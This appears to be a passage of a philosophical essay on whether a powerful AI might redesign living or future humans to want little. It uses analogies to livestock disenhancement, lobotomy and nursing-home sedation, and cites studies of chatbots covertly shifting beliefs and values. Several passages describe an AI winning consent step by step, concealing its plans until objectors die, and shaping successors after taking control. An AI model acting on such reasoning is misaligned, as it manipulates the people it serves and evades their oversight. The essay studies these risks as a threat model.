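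Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher the paper cites, proposes that people choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and future selves' values. If we leave out the past self and give the present self a weight of *a* and the altered self a weight of 1 − *a*, the altered life scores 2*a* + 10(1 − *a*) and the unaltered life scores 8*a* + 3(1 − *a*). The altered life scores higher whenever *a* is less than 7/13, or about 0.54. With equal weights, it scores 6 and the unaltered life scores 5.5.

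This is a reasonable way for someone to think about her own future, but it is risky when somebody else designs the future self. The AI could change the answer without making the altered life any better, by also making the altered self despise her old life. If she rated her old life 0 instead of 3, the altered life would win for any *a* below 0.625.

### Gratitude afterwards

The altered woman would presumably thank the AI sincerely. But if the AI had left her alone, she would have been glad of that too, since she rated the altered life only 2. She would approve of either choice afterward, so her approval can't show which one was right. An AI able to redesign people could make them grateful for almost anything, even blindness.

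Gratitude is better evidence that someone was helped when the helper did not create the gratitude. Someone whose friends pressed her to stop drinking may thank them years later. She could have resented them instead, and she can point to things she cared about even while she drank, such as her health and her children. If an AI cured a person's chronic pain without changing her judgement, her thanks would likewise be some evidence that it had helped her. Her thanks still would not amount to permission, just as forgiving a thief does not mean the thief was entitled to the money.

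Current chatbots are a mild example of how influence can produce approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

People objected much less when the model had changed what they believed than when it had changed what they did. In about 50 instances, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs that the model had endorsed. Most still expressed belief, not regret, even though some had ended relationships or lost money. In about 50 others, users had sent personal messages that the model wrote for them, and they often regretted it at once. One complained, "It wasn't me." In a separate set of rated conversations,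 approval was above average when users had adopted false beliefs and below average when they had acted on the model's words against their own values.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found something similar in experiments with nearly 4,000 Americans. They told language models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could shift belief in either direction, and participants steered towards the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than participants steered away from it did. Later corrections reversed the effect, which suggests that the participants could still judge evidence, an ability that a redesigned person might not keep.

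### Agreeing to every step

Soares thinks an AI might never need to force anything on anyone. In the exchange with Christiano, he imagined creatures with somewhat inconsistent preferences who endorse each change as it comes but end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

Suppose, for example, that there are five possible lives, numbered 0 to 4, each a little more comfortable than the last and a little less like life 0. A person living any one of them rates it 8 and the next one 9. Lives further ahead seem stranger to her, so she rates the life two steps away 7, the one three steps away 5, and the one four steps away 2. She starts in life 0 and agrees to move to life 1. Her values shift slightly with the move, so she now rates life 2 a 9 and agrees again. After four moves she is living life 4, which she rated 2 at the start.

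If the AI knew where the steps led and described only the next one, it withheld something important, and even her first agreement was invalid. Full disclosure would help, but she might accept life 1 intending to stop there and then find that her new self wanted to go on. She could ask the AI in advance to refuse her later requests for further changes, but it would then have to choose between her earlier and later wishes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an everyday example of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow.

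People also change gradually in ordinary life. Many are happy at sixty with a life they would have found dismal at twenty, and nobody has wronged them. Soares's case seems objectionable because someone else might choose the steps for where they lead. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a related point about training AI on people's moral judgements, which shift over time. Developers should take some shifts into account and perhaps ignore others. To tell them apart, they need to know what caused each shift, which is hard when the AI itself may be the cause.

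### Contentment with limited options

People also come to want less without being redesigned by an AI. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an *adaptive preference*, one formed by adjusting to limited options, so satisfying it is weak evidence of a good life. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible. The fox doesn't notice its preference changing, and the preference would probably change back if the grapes came within reach.

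The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poor women in India, some of whom did not regard malnutrition or unequal pay as wrongs because they had never known anything else. She argued that their lack of complaint could not show that they had enough, and proposed judging their lives by what they were able to do and be.

This approach makes it easy for outsiders to dismiss whatever poor people say they want. Serene Khader, who has written about adaptive preferences and women's empowerment, is more cautious. She is suspicious only of preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably revise in better ones. On her account, many women who seem to accept their lot are making sensible trade-offs among bad options.

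Donald Bruckner goes further in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) and argues that such preferences can be rational. A runner whose knees give out may come to love swimming, and it would be odd to tell her that her pleasure doesn't count. A person who never adjusted to anything would be miserable.

Redesign by an AI is a worse case than either the fox or the swimmer. The fox can try a grape if someone lowers them, and the swimmer can try running if her knees recover. People an AI had altered to be content with very little might stay content with that even when the AI offered them more, because it had removed the part of them that would have responded. Khader's test would then not flag their contentment as suspect, since better conditions would not lead them to revise it. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether they would have revised it with the capacities they had before.

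### Eight ways to choose between selves

Carroll and colleagues formalize the problem of changing preferences. Researchers usually model an AI's choices as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores each move. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total score. In their version, the reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub> depends on θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can also change θ, so the best policy may depend on which θ is used to score it.

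In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but once he believes, he scores each further exposure at +100. An AI that maximizes the total of these scores will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead and adds up scores in this way will make the change.

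They compare eight notions of alignment. The table below applies each one to the woman with two possible selves, assuming that her ratings are scores per year, that her present self judges the first year, and that her values would stay the same without the AI.

| Notion of alignment | Whose scores count | Alter her? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self living through each year | Yes, if she lives more than four years |
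| Final reward | The self she ends up as | Yes |
| Initial reward | The self she starts as | No |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have become without the AI | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self living through each year, but the AI may not affect how her values develop | No |
| Myopic reward | Her current self, judging only the next step | No |
| Privileged reward | Whichever self the designers consider the right judge | Depends on their choice |
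| ParetoUD | Every self, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | No |

On the real-time measure, the alteration loses six points in the first year and gains two in each later year, so its total becomes positive in the fifth.

Five of the eight would protect her, but each fails in other cases. If Bob is already a believer, an AI that serves his initial self will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to doubt. In another example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, so the same kind of AI pushes him into a life he comes to hate. The myopic AI would take the other woman through all four of Soares's steps, because at each one her current self prefers the next life. The natural-shifts and constrained versions would not help people develop in ways they couldn't have managed alone.

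The last notion, ParetoUD (Pareto unambiguous desirability), allows only policies that every possible self rates at least as highly as inaction. From these, it picks one that can't be made better for one self without being made worse for another. But inaction may be the only policy that qualifies. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can either add value cautiously and risk doing almost nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong.

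ParetoUD also depends heavily on what happens when the AI does nothing. If the woman would then starve, which both her selves might rate 0, even her present self prefers the altered life, which she rates 2. Both selves therefore approve, and the AI may proceed. The case of the freezing tenants has the same problem. The model can't solve it, because someone has to decide what the AI owes people before it asks for their consent.

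Carroll and colleagues suggest that the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles the final-reward notion, because people judge answers after reading them. The final-reward notion is one of those that would alter the woman, so this resemblance slightly supports the forecast, although rating an answer is very different from being redesigned.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think an AI that followed ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They think influence on people's preferences is unavoidable, so they would limit it. One of their limits, reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied people may be with the whole process, judged by the preferences they end up with. By itself, this limit would allow any redesign that left people grateful, so most of the protection would have to come from their separate limits on manipulation.

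### Can current systems change what people want?

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that secretly argued against their first ratings. High ratings fell from an average of about 7.5 to 7.0 straight afterwards and 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose by more, from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, although only about half the participants had given any. Ratings hardly changed for acts that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot.

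The participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants did not notice the persuasion, but the evidence is indirect and the sample was small. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, though Teng and colleagues report that this does not explain their result.

An AI may influence people's priorities without trying to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults give advice on real dilemmas. Some first talked the dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any values. These participants then gave more priority to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones than people who read a fixed AI-written list of considerations.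 The difference was small to moderate, and it had almost vanished by the next task.

Preferences about AI itself may be easier to change. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI on a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The share choosing AI rose by nearly 12 percentage points among those assigned to personal topics and barely changed among those assigned to impersonal ones. Shi and colleagues recorded stated preferences and did not track whom people actually turned to.

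In the shorter experiments, people who had asked for a human listener but got an AI became more likely to choose an AI next time. This looks like later endorsement of something they hadn't agreed to. But they had also learned that the AI was more supportive than they expected. Someone who tries an unfamiliar food and likes it changes her preference in much the same way, and that is no cause for worry.

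*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence against large effects. The experiment assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that chatbot had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

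This is less reassuring about consent to redesign. An AI that needed people's permission would have to raise the subject openly, and open persuasion was the kind that worked. But changing someone's mind about an economic policy is much easier than persuading her to give up her ambitions or her capacity for grief, and nobody has tested whether a chatbot could do that. Patients who doubt a surgeon's advice can ask another surgeon, but people weighing an AI's offer to redesign them would need advisers the AI had not already persuaded.

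## What if the people redesigned do not exist yet?

An AI could leave everyone now alive as they are and shape the people who come after them, so it would not have to persuade anyone to give up their ambitions. This is closer to what happens on farms. Breeders change chickens by deciding which ones hatch. Farmers dehorn calves and castrate piglets, but they seldom change what a living animal wants or feels.

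The objection from consent doesn't apply to this second route, because nobody can ask a person who does not exist. A rule against editing anyone who has not agreed would protect a living adult, but its implications for an embryo are unclear, and it doesn't cover the choice of which egg and sperm to combine. The rule can't be extended to the unborn without forbidding ordinary parenthood, because no child has agreed to be conceived.

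A patient AI would also lose little by waiting. In the earlier invented numbers, editing a person saved 98 units of resources. If that saving is yearly, and everyone now alive lives for another 50 years and is then replaced by one redesigned successor, leaving a living person alone uses 4,900 extra units in all. Over the first thousand years, the AI would lose only 5% of what it could have saved by editing everyone at once. An AI that strictly respected the refusals of the living could therefore still redesign humanity with a delay of about two generations.

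### The hen that would not have hatched

Moral objections to this route run into the *non-identity problem*, the difficulty of saying who is harmed when a choice decides which individuals will exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the problem famous. In a typical example, a woman has a temporary illness, and if she conceives now, her child will probably have a serious disability but a life worth living. If she waits three months, she can expect a healthy child. Most people think she should wait. But the healthy child would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. If she doesn't wait, her child can't complain of being worse off, because that child would otherwise never have existed.

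Clare Palmer applied the problem to blind hens in a 2011 reply to Thompson, who had written that disenhanced animals would be better off than they might otherwise have been. Palmer objects that the alternative to blind hen A is a different hen, B, rather than A with sight. If harming someone means making them worse off than they would have been, breeders have not harmed A, and they have not benefited her either. Palmer argues in *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?* that the same is true of pedigree dogs with predictable health problems, since a healthier litter would have consisted of other dogs.

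This makes Thompson's puzzle harder because each side loses an argument. Opponents can't say that breeders deprived the blind hen of sight, since she never had it. Reformers can't say that they spared her a sighted hen's injuries, only that the barn contains less suffering.

Appealing to rights doesn't help much, because before the hen exists there is nobody whose rights a breeder could violate. Palmer concludes that a believer in animal rights should object to how farmers use the hen after she hatches, not to the breeding itself. This reasoning would still protect humans substantially, since an AI would owe decent treatment to the people it had designed. But if it had designed them to want very little, it might claim that it could treat them decently while giving them almost nothing.

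The argument covers only lives worth living. A creature whose life is mostly misery can have a complaint about being created at all, and some lame broilers may be in that position. Redesigned humans would have no such complaint if the AI did its work well, because they would be content. The non-identity problem therefore gives the AI a better defence than it gives much of the poultry industry.

### Wilbur's complaint

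Some changes before birth do not affect who will be born. McMahan and Savulescu (2023), in *Reasons and Reproduction*, compare two ways a couple could deliberately have a deaf child. The couple could create several embryos and choose one that would be deaf, or edit the genes of an embryo that would have become a hearing child. McMahan and Savulescu assume for the sake of argument that deafness is a disadvantage, which some deaf people dispute. On that assumption, editing makes the child worse off than the same child would otherwise have been, while choosing makes nobody worse off, because a hearing child from another embryo would have been a different person.

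Monsó and Hintze rely on this distinction to give Wilbur, their imaginary pig without unpleasant feelings, grounds for complaint. They stipulate that engineers altered an existing embryo rather than choosing which embryo to conceive, so Wilbur lost something he would otherwise have had. A second imaginary pig, Wilma, might have the same mind and the same life as Wilbur but come from a line that breeders selected for that mind. Wilma could never have been a pig who grieved for her companions, as Wilbur could, so if harm requires making someone worse off, only Wilbur was harmed.

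It seems odd for so much to depend on whether an edit changes an individual or creates a different one, and the distinction is also hard to apply. McMahan and Savulescu think that a radical edit might bring a different individual into existence, at least if people were never early embryos. Changing an embryo's sex might do this, while slightly changing its eye colour would not. Deafness falls in between, and they ask readers to grant that it leaves the child's identity intact. Removing every unpleasant feeling is a much bigger change. The more the engineers change Wilbur, the less clear it is that they took something from him rather than creating a different pig.

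In practice, editing embryos would also involve choosing among them. Sparrow (2021), in *Human germline genome editing*, notes that editing may change only some of an embryo's cells and can have unintended effects elsewhere in the genome. Clinics would therefore edit several embryos, test them and implant one or more of the best. A child born this way might well not have existed without the editing, so Sparrow doubts that the editing would harm or benefit her.

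Magni (2024), in *Is Germline Genome Editing Identity-Affecting?*, disagrees about the case of He Jiankui, who edited human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Magni replies that time passes between selecting embryos and modifying them, so a doctor could change his mind and leave the selected embryos as they are, and the same children would then be born unedited.

Farm animals are a less difficult case. Companies edit a few founding animals and breed from them, so most edited pigs inherit the change and are in Wilma's position.

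An AI with much better tools than a clinic has might reliably edit a single embryo, without testing several and choosing among them. The resulting person would have Wilbur's complaint. An AI that wanted to avoid this could choose among embryos instead and produce much the same population. It might not even need to handle embryos, because anything that affects when people meet and have children also affects which children they have. A few generations after an AI took control, hardly anyone alive would have existed without it.

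### A wrong without a victim

Few people would conclude that the AI had done nothing wrong. McMahan and Savulescu describe three views about reasons to promote welfare. On the comparative view, harming someone means doing what is worse for that person. On the impersonal view, a worse life makes the outcome worse, no matter who lives it. The two-tier view includes both kinds of reason but usually gives more weight to effects on a particular individual. The table applies these views to a change that leaves someone with a good life, but not as good as an unaltered person would have.

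| View | Choosing a different embryo | Editing the same embryo |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparative** | No objection | Objection |
| **Impersonal** | Objection | Equally strong objection |
| **Two-tier** | Weaker objection | Stronger objection |

McMahan and Savulescu reject the comparative view because it implies that there is nothing wrong with creating a person whose life will be utterly miserable. They reject the impersonal view partly because it implies that there is generally a stronger reason to create a happy person than to save someone's life. This leaves the two-tier view, on which there is a reason not to breed Wilma and a stronger reason not to edit Wilbur.

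Impersonal reasons give a strong objection to one-for-one replacement. If people who can't grieve or strive have worse lives than people who can, then a world of eight billion of them is worse than a world of eight billion people as they are now. But redesigned people need fewer resources, so an AI could support more of them. With 1,000 units of resources, it could support ten people as they are now, at 100 units each, or 500 redesigned people, at 2 each.

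Suppose that an unedited life is worth 10 and an edited life is worth 1, by a standard that counts everything the AI's own standard leaves out. The ten unedited lives add up to 100 and the 500 edited lives to 500, so someone who simply totals welfare should prefer the redesign. This resembles Parfit's *repugnant conclusion*, that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Palmer warns that an impersonal defence of disenhancement could lead to a similar conclusion about livestock, with farmers producing ever more animals. An impersonal objection to redesign therefore needs a measure of how good a population is other than its total welfare.

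In *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context*, Murphy and Kabasenche reject the idea of impersonal harm as empty, because such a harm is harmful to nobody. They accept that disenhanced animals are not worse off than they would have been, and look for the wrong in the character of the act. On this approach, the woman who would not wait three months can be blamed for caring too little about how her child's life would go, even if nobody can show that she harmed the child. Murphy and Kabasenche would similarly criticise people who disenhanced animals just to feel less guilty about farming them.

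Objecting to the attitude behind an act avoids the non-identity problem, because an act can show indifference whoever is born as a result. But Palmer thinks people could pursue disenhancement with humility, respect and compassion, and a sincere AI benefactor might likewise show no obvious vice. If the AI also made nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, the case against the redesign would have to rest mainly on the claim that its result is bad even though it is worse for nobody.

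The verdict on designing successors is therefore less secure than the verdict on altering living people against their will. But the forecast is, if anything, stronger, because some kinds of concern for humans don't extend to the unborn. Soares's pseudokindness, for instance, covers only weak agents who already exist. An AI could be pseudokind to everyone alive and still have no reason to care what their successors are like, except to the extent that living people do.

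### What people want for their descendants

People alive today care what future people will be like. Parents have hopes for their children, and people without children may still care whether anyone will speak their language in 500 years. Animals are not known to have preferences of this kind. A hen's choice of mate affects what her chicks are like, and she may defend them once they hatch, but there is no sign that she cares what sort of birds her descendants will be.

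Designing humanity's successors could therefore wrong people alive today, even if the successors had no complaint. People alive today would lose their say over something that matters to them, and perhaps over how they have children. This is another difference from livestock, and it does not depend on solving the non-identity problem.

Some deaf people take pride in deaf culture and would like to have a deaf child. McMahan and Savulescu think the law should let them select a deaf embryo but not edit a hearing embryo to be deaf. On this view, parents should have some freedom to act on their wishes, but those wishes do not justify everything they might do to a child.

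Wishes about what distant descendants will believe seem weaker still. Many Europeans in 1700 would have been appalled to learn how few of their descendants would go to church, but few of the descendants who stay away think they have wronged anybody. It is more reasonable to want later generations to work out their own values than to want them to keep ours. An AI that designed people to be content with little could frustrate both wishes.

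These preferences count against the forecast if the AI gives them weight. Christiano's helper, which drops a plan when people object, would ask living people about its plans for their successors. But each generation would have to object again. Suppose people agreed to one modest change, such as having children who were slightly easier to please. Those children would grow up and decide about the next change using the values the first one had given them. This is Soares's series of small steps spread over several lifetimes, so no one who agreed to the first change would live to see where the series led.

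An AI that cared only about people's distress, and not about their wishes as such, could solve the problem more simply by keeping its plans secret until the people who would have objected were dead.

### Designer and designed

In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) objects to the relationship that genetic design creates between the designer and the person designed. He considers parents who choose a child's genetic traits to suit their own preferences. He thinks people can deal with one another as free and equal only if each can regard herself as the author of her own life. Upbringing also shapes a child, but largely through reasons she can later question and reject. She can't do this with a genetic design, because her parents fixed their intention in her body before she could answer. She also can't change places with them, since the product can't "draw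 up a design for its designer".

Habermas makes an exception for preventing extreme suffering, because we can reasonably assume that the future person would agree to it. Otherwise, he thinks, nobody can know what will be good for someone who does not exist yet, since even an excellent memory can be bad for a person who would like to forget.

This looks like a promising way to avoid the non-identity problem, because a relationship can be unequal even if neither party is worse off than they would have been. But Habermas's main example is a person who knows that somebody altered her, would have existed without the alteration, and rejects it. An AI could produce people who met none of these conditions.

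The AI could hide what it had done, though Habermas thinks this would add deception to the original wrong. It could design the whole person, so that she had no unaltered self to compare with the altered one, but Habermas replies that other people could still object for her. It could also make her pleased with her design.

Contentment with the design is the hardest of these for Habermas to deal with. In *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, Pugh (2014) separates two of Habermas's arguments. One concerns clashes between the parents' plan and the child's wishes, as when parents select for mathematical talent and the child wants to be a musician. An AI that designed the wishes along with the talents would prevent such clashes. The other argument is that a person can see herself as free only if her origins lay outside anyone's control. This argument would still apply to a contented person, but it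 is harder to accept. Pugh notes that curing a disease in an embryo also removes an element of chance from its origins, and Habermas allows such cures.

Fenton (2006), in *Liberal Eugenics and Human Nature*, denies that genetic design would create a new kind of inequality. Parents already have great power over what their children become, and many other relationships are unequal, yet human rights give people equal standing. As long as designed people could still think for themselves and reject the way things are, Fenton sees no reason why they couldn't address their makers as equals. Fenton's less serious objection is that Habermas treats human nature as fixed. *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* defends Habermas against this, since he clearly recognises that genetic engineering could change human nature.

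Habermas's argument is stronger against an AI than against the parents he had in mind. Fenton's answer is persuasive about parents because children grow up, parents grow old, and both live under the same laws. Pugh also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects descendants to have better technology than their designers and so to be able to frustrate the design. Neither reply works well for a powerful AI, which need not grow old or hand over control and would probably keep better technology than the people it designed. Designing people for contentment might also remove their ability to reject the way things are, which Fenton's answer depends on.

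Some of this inequality would exist even if the AI designed nobody, as Sparrow's argument about kind masters implies. Design makes it worse because the more powerful party also decides what the weaker one will be inclined to object to. This strengthens the verdict, and it has no clear parallel on farms, because few people think a hen and her breeder would otherwise deal with each other as equals.

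The loss of equal standing with people does little to weaken the forecast, because it would give an AI a reason to stop only if the AI valued that standing. An AI whose goals include only a weak concern for human welfare might want people to do well by the AI's own standard without wanting to be answerable to them.

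## Has being human protected people from being altered for their own good?

Many humans have also been cared for by people who wanted them to do well and did not have to answer to them. Psychiatric patients, disabled children and old people with dementia are the same species as their carers, and many have relatives who can speak for them. Carers have still altered large numbers of them, permanently or for as long as a drug lasted, in ways that also made them easier to look after.

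These cases support the forecast better than blind hens do, because they happened and the people responsible mostly said they were helping. Cheap alternatives, or outsiders with some power over the carers, did more to restrain them than the fact that the patients were human. But others had judged most of the patients unable to decide for themselves, so the cases are poor evidence about how people treat competent adults.

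### Lobotomy

A lobotomy cuts connections between the brain's frontal lobes and the rest of the brain. The first took place in Portugal in 1935, and the last in the United States apparently in 1967, according to Posner's *Frequently asked questions about lobotomy*. *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025) gives the early results. Egas Moniz, the neurologist who introduced the operation, reported that 35% of his first 20 patients lost all their symptoms, 35% improved slightly and 30% did not improve. In 1936, the neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts operated on the first American patient, Alice Hammatt, who had depression. Six days later she was agitated, disoriented and having trouble with language, but the operation still counted as a success.

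Doctors offered lobotomy as relief from torment. *From lobotomy to connectomics* describes psychiatry before the operation as short of money and treatments, with patients living in poor conditions in overcrowded asylums. Hospitals therefore gained from anything that made patients quieter or got them discharged. Walter Freeman toured the country under the slogan "Lobotomy gets them home" and in 1952 performed 228 operations in two weeks for West Virginia's state hospitals, according to Mental Floss' *Walter Jackson Freeman, Father of the Lobotomy*. Hospitals in Devon, England, first tried the surgery in 1943 and hoped it would benefit staff as well as patients, *Family influence and psychiatric care* reports.

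In *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context*, Murphy and Kabasenche put the number of American operations between 1936 and 1956 at about 60,000, which is probably at the high end. *A Brief Look at the Use of Psychosurgery* (2020) describes a national survey of 855 institutions that found a total of 9,991 operations from 1935 to mid-August 1949. The survey missed some operations done elsewhere, but if its total is roughly right, surgeons would have had to perform nearly 7,000 a year from then until the end of 1956 to reach 60,000. *Your Book Review*, an essay on the history *Great and Desperate Cures*, gives a total of around 50,000.

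Murphy and Kabasenche also report that 60% of the patients were women, although men outnumbered women in state hospitals. The historian Jack Pressman, quoted in *The Gender Affirmative Treatment Model for Youth with Gender Dysphoria*, put the national rate for women at twice the rate for men. The two figures are consistent if women made up about 43% of the patients from whom doctors chose. The imbalance may have been greater in Ontario, where Western Libraries cites limited data in which women made up 74% of cases from 1948 to 1952.

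Pressman called the imbalance "an enduring mystery". Murphy and Kabasenche attribute it to psychiatrists' belief that a woman could return to domestic life after the operation more easily than a man could return to a career. If they are right, doctors were willing to take more away from people they expected less of. An AI that expected very little of humans might reason the same way.

Patients' objections seem to have done little to protect them. *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* reports that surgeons lobotomised some institutionalised or incapacitated patients without informed consent, and may have operated on prisoners for bad behaviour rather than illness. Social standing didn't guarantee safety either, since Pressman found that some lobotomy patients came from powerful families.

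The psychiatrist Peter Breggin condemned lobotomy for this lack of consent. Murphy and Kabasenche doubt that this explains why most people now condemn it, because anyone ill enough to be a candidate probably couldn't have given meaningful consent. Their argument seems hasty, because depression like Hammatt's doesn't automatically make someone unable to decide about an operation. Doctors who assumed that it did had no reason to ask for consent.

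Murphy and Kabasenche explain well what else was wrong with the surgery. They concede that some patients may have felt better afterwards, but argue that it also destroyed capacities for good experiences, so doctors should have tried every less incapacitating treatment first. The surgery could also destroy the capacity to object. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* lists apathy and loss of will among its effects. Doctors could easily record a patient with no will to complain as improved, much as someone could record the imaginary pig Wilbur as content.

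Drugs did the most to end lobotomy. *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* describes drug treatment as decisive, though it also credits criticism from other doctors and growing public awareness of the damage. The FDA approved chlorpromazine, the first of the new psychiatric drugs, in 1954. The research law that led to the Belmont Report, a founding statement of modern consent principles, came in 1974, after the practice had ended.

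Chlorpromazine was far better than brain surgery, and patients could stop taking it, but it still worked by changing the patient. *Mental health outcomes before psychotropic medications* notes that people at the time praised the "euphoric quietude" it produced, and that state hospitals then had fewer resources for social and occupational care.

### Ashley

The case of the girl known as Ashley X is harder to judge, because her parents were devoted to her and she could not have given an opinion. She was born with a brain impairment that left her unable to walk, talk, eat or roll over, and she would remain at the developmental level of a three-month-old. In 2004 doctors in Seattle gave her high doses of oestrogen to stunt her growth, and removed her uterus and breast buds. Murphy and Kabasenche say she was about seven, while *Disability*, a philosophical paper, says she was nine.

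The treatment was meant to spare her menstrual pain and other discomfort, and to keep her light enough for her carers to move easily. Her parents said they wanted to improve her quality of life and "not to convenience her caregivers". Those aims are hard to separate, because a child whose parents can still lift her is likely to go out more and spend less time in bed. This overlap also makes it easy to justify a treatment as good for the patient when it is done for the carer's convenience.

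*Disability* defends the treatment, assuming that it improved Ashley's wellbeing. It defines disability in terms of welfare, so whether a change disables someone depends on how it affects her life in her circumstances. By that definition the treatment enhanced Ashley, even though it took her further from the human norm. Shriver's definition of disenhancement treats the blind hen the same way. Both definitions rely heavily on someone measuring welfare correctly, and neither Ashley nor the hen can correct a mistake.

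Disability-rights critics argued that people should have changed Ashley's surroundings instead of her body. Hoists and more paid help would have removed much of the reason to keep her small, but no social change would have enabled her to talk, so the argument is less persuasive about her condition as a whole. Murphy and Kabasenche accept that the second-best argument has some force here, because Ashley had to live with her impairments while society decided what to change. They think it has much less force on farms, where companies would plan to alter animals on an industrial scale. Even defenders of Ashley's treatment thought doctors should use it very rarely.

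The hospital's ethics committee approved the treatment, and the public learned of it only afterwards. In 2007 the Washington Protection and Advocacy System, a watchdog for disabled people's rights, concluded that the hospital had broken state law by removing Ashley's uterus without a court order. The hospital agreed to obtain one in future cases. A court might have agreed with her parents, but a hearing would have let someone outside her family and medical team argue against the treatment.

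### Sedation in nursing homes

Unlike Ashley, many nursing-home residents with dementia can say what is bothering them. Antipsychotic drugs are meant for disorders such as schizophrenia, but they can also sedate people. The FDA has not approved them for dementia and warns that they may increase the risk of death in elderly people who have it. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, forbids homes to use drugs as *chemical restraints*, which are drugs given to control residents for the convenience of staff rather than to treat a medical symptom.

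The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed federal inspections of 40 homes for *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026). In Virginia, a woman with dementia shouted at night when staff took a long time to answer her call light, and the home gave the shouting as its reason for drugging her. The same home drugged a man who kept trying to get back into bed after staff had put him in his wheelchair. Both residents had made their wishes fairly clear, but their carers treated what they were communicating as a symptom and drugged them for it.

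Some of the alternatives to medication were very simple. One woman became upset when staff sprayed her with a shower nozzle, but was much calmer when they poured the water from a cup. The home gave her antipsychotics and left the cup out of her care plan. Another resident, aged 102, let staff change her brief if someone explained what was happening. A director of nursing told inspectors that medication was "fastest and easiest", and a psychiatrist said that the drugs were more for the staff's benefit.

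The inspector general did not choose the 40 homes to represent all homes, so these examples can't show how common such treatment is. Some uses of the drugs are also easier to defend. The Daily Record (2026) notes that families and caregivers often turn to them when a patient is violent and a danger to someone. The American Psychiatric Association accepts brief use at the lowest dose for severe, dangerous or very distressing symptoms, but only after staff have tried other approaches.

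Staffing seems to affect antipsychotic use in nursing homes. *Staffing and Antipsychotic Medication Use in Nursing Homes and Neighborhood Deprivation* (Travers, Hade and colleagues, 2024) compared 10,966 American nursing homes using 2019 data, counting residents who received an antipsychotic without a diagnosis of schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome.

| Nursing time per resident per day | Residents given antipsychotics, very poor neighbourhoods | Residents given antipsychotics, other neighbourhoods |
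|---|---|---|
| Under 3 hours | 19.2% | 17.1% |
| 3 to 4.1 hours | 15.0% | 13.9% |

In homes with more than 4.1 hours, the neighbourhood made no significant difference. Travers and colleagues caution that these associations are not causal, and homes with few staff may differ in other ways. But we would expect this pattern if drugs were partly a substitute for nurses, as cheap alterations to livestock are for better barns.

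Since 2012, the federal government has tried to reduce use of these drugs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates the homes, publishes each home's rate and counts it towards a public star rating. CMS's *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* reports that the share of long-stay residents receiving antipsychotics fell from 23.9% in late 2011 to 14.2% in the second quarter of 2025. These figures cover residents with and without dementia but exclude anyone with one of the three exempt diagnoses.

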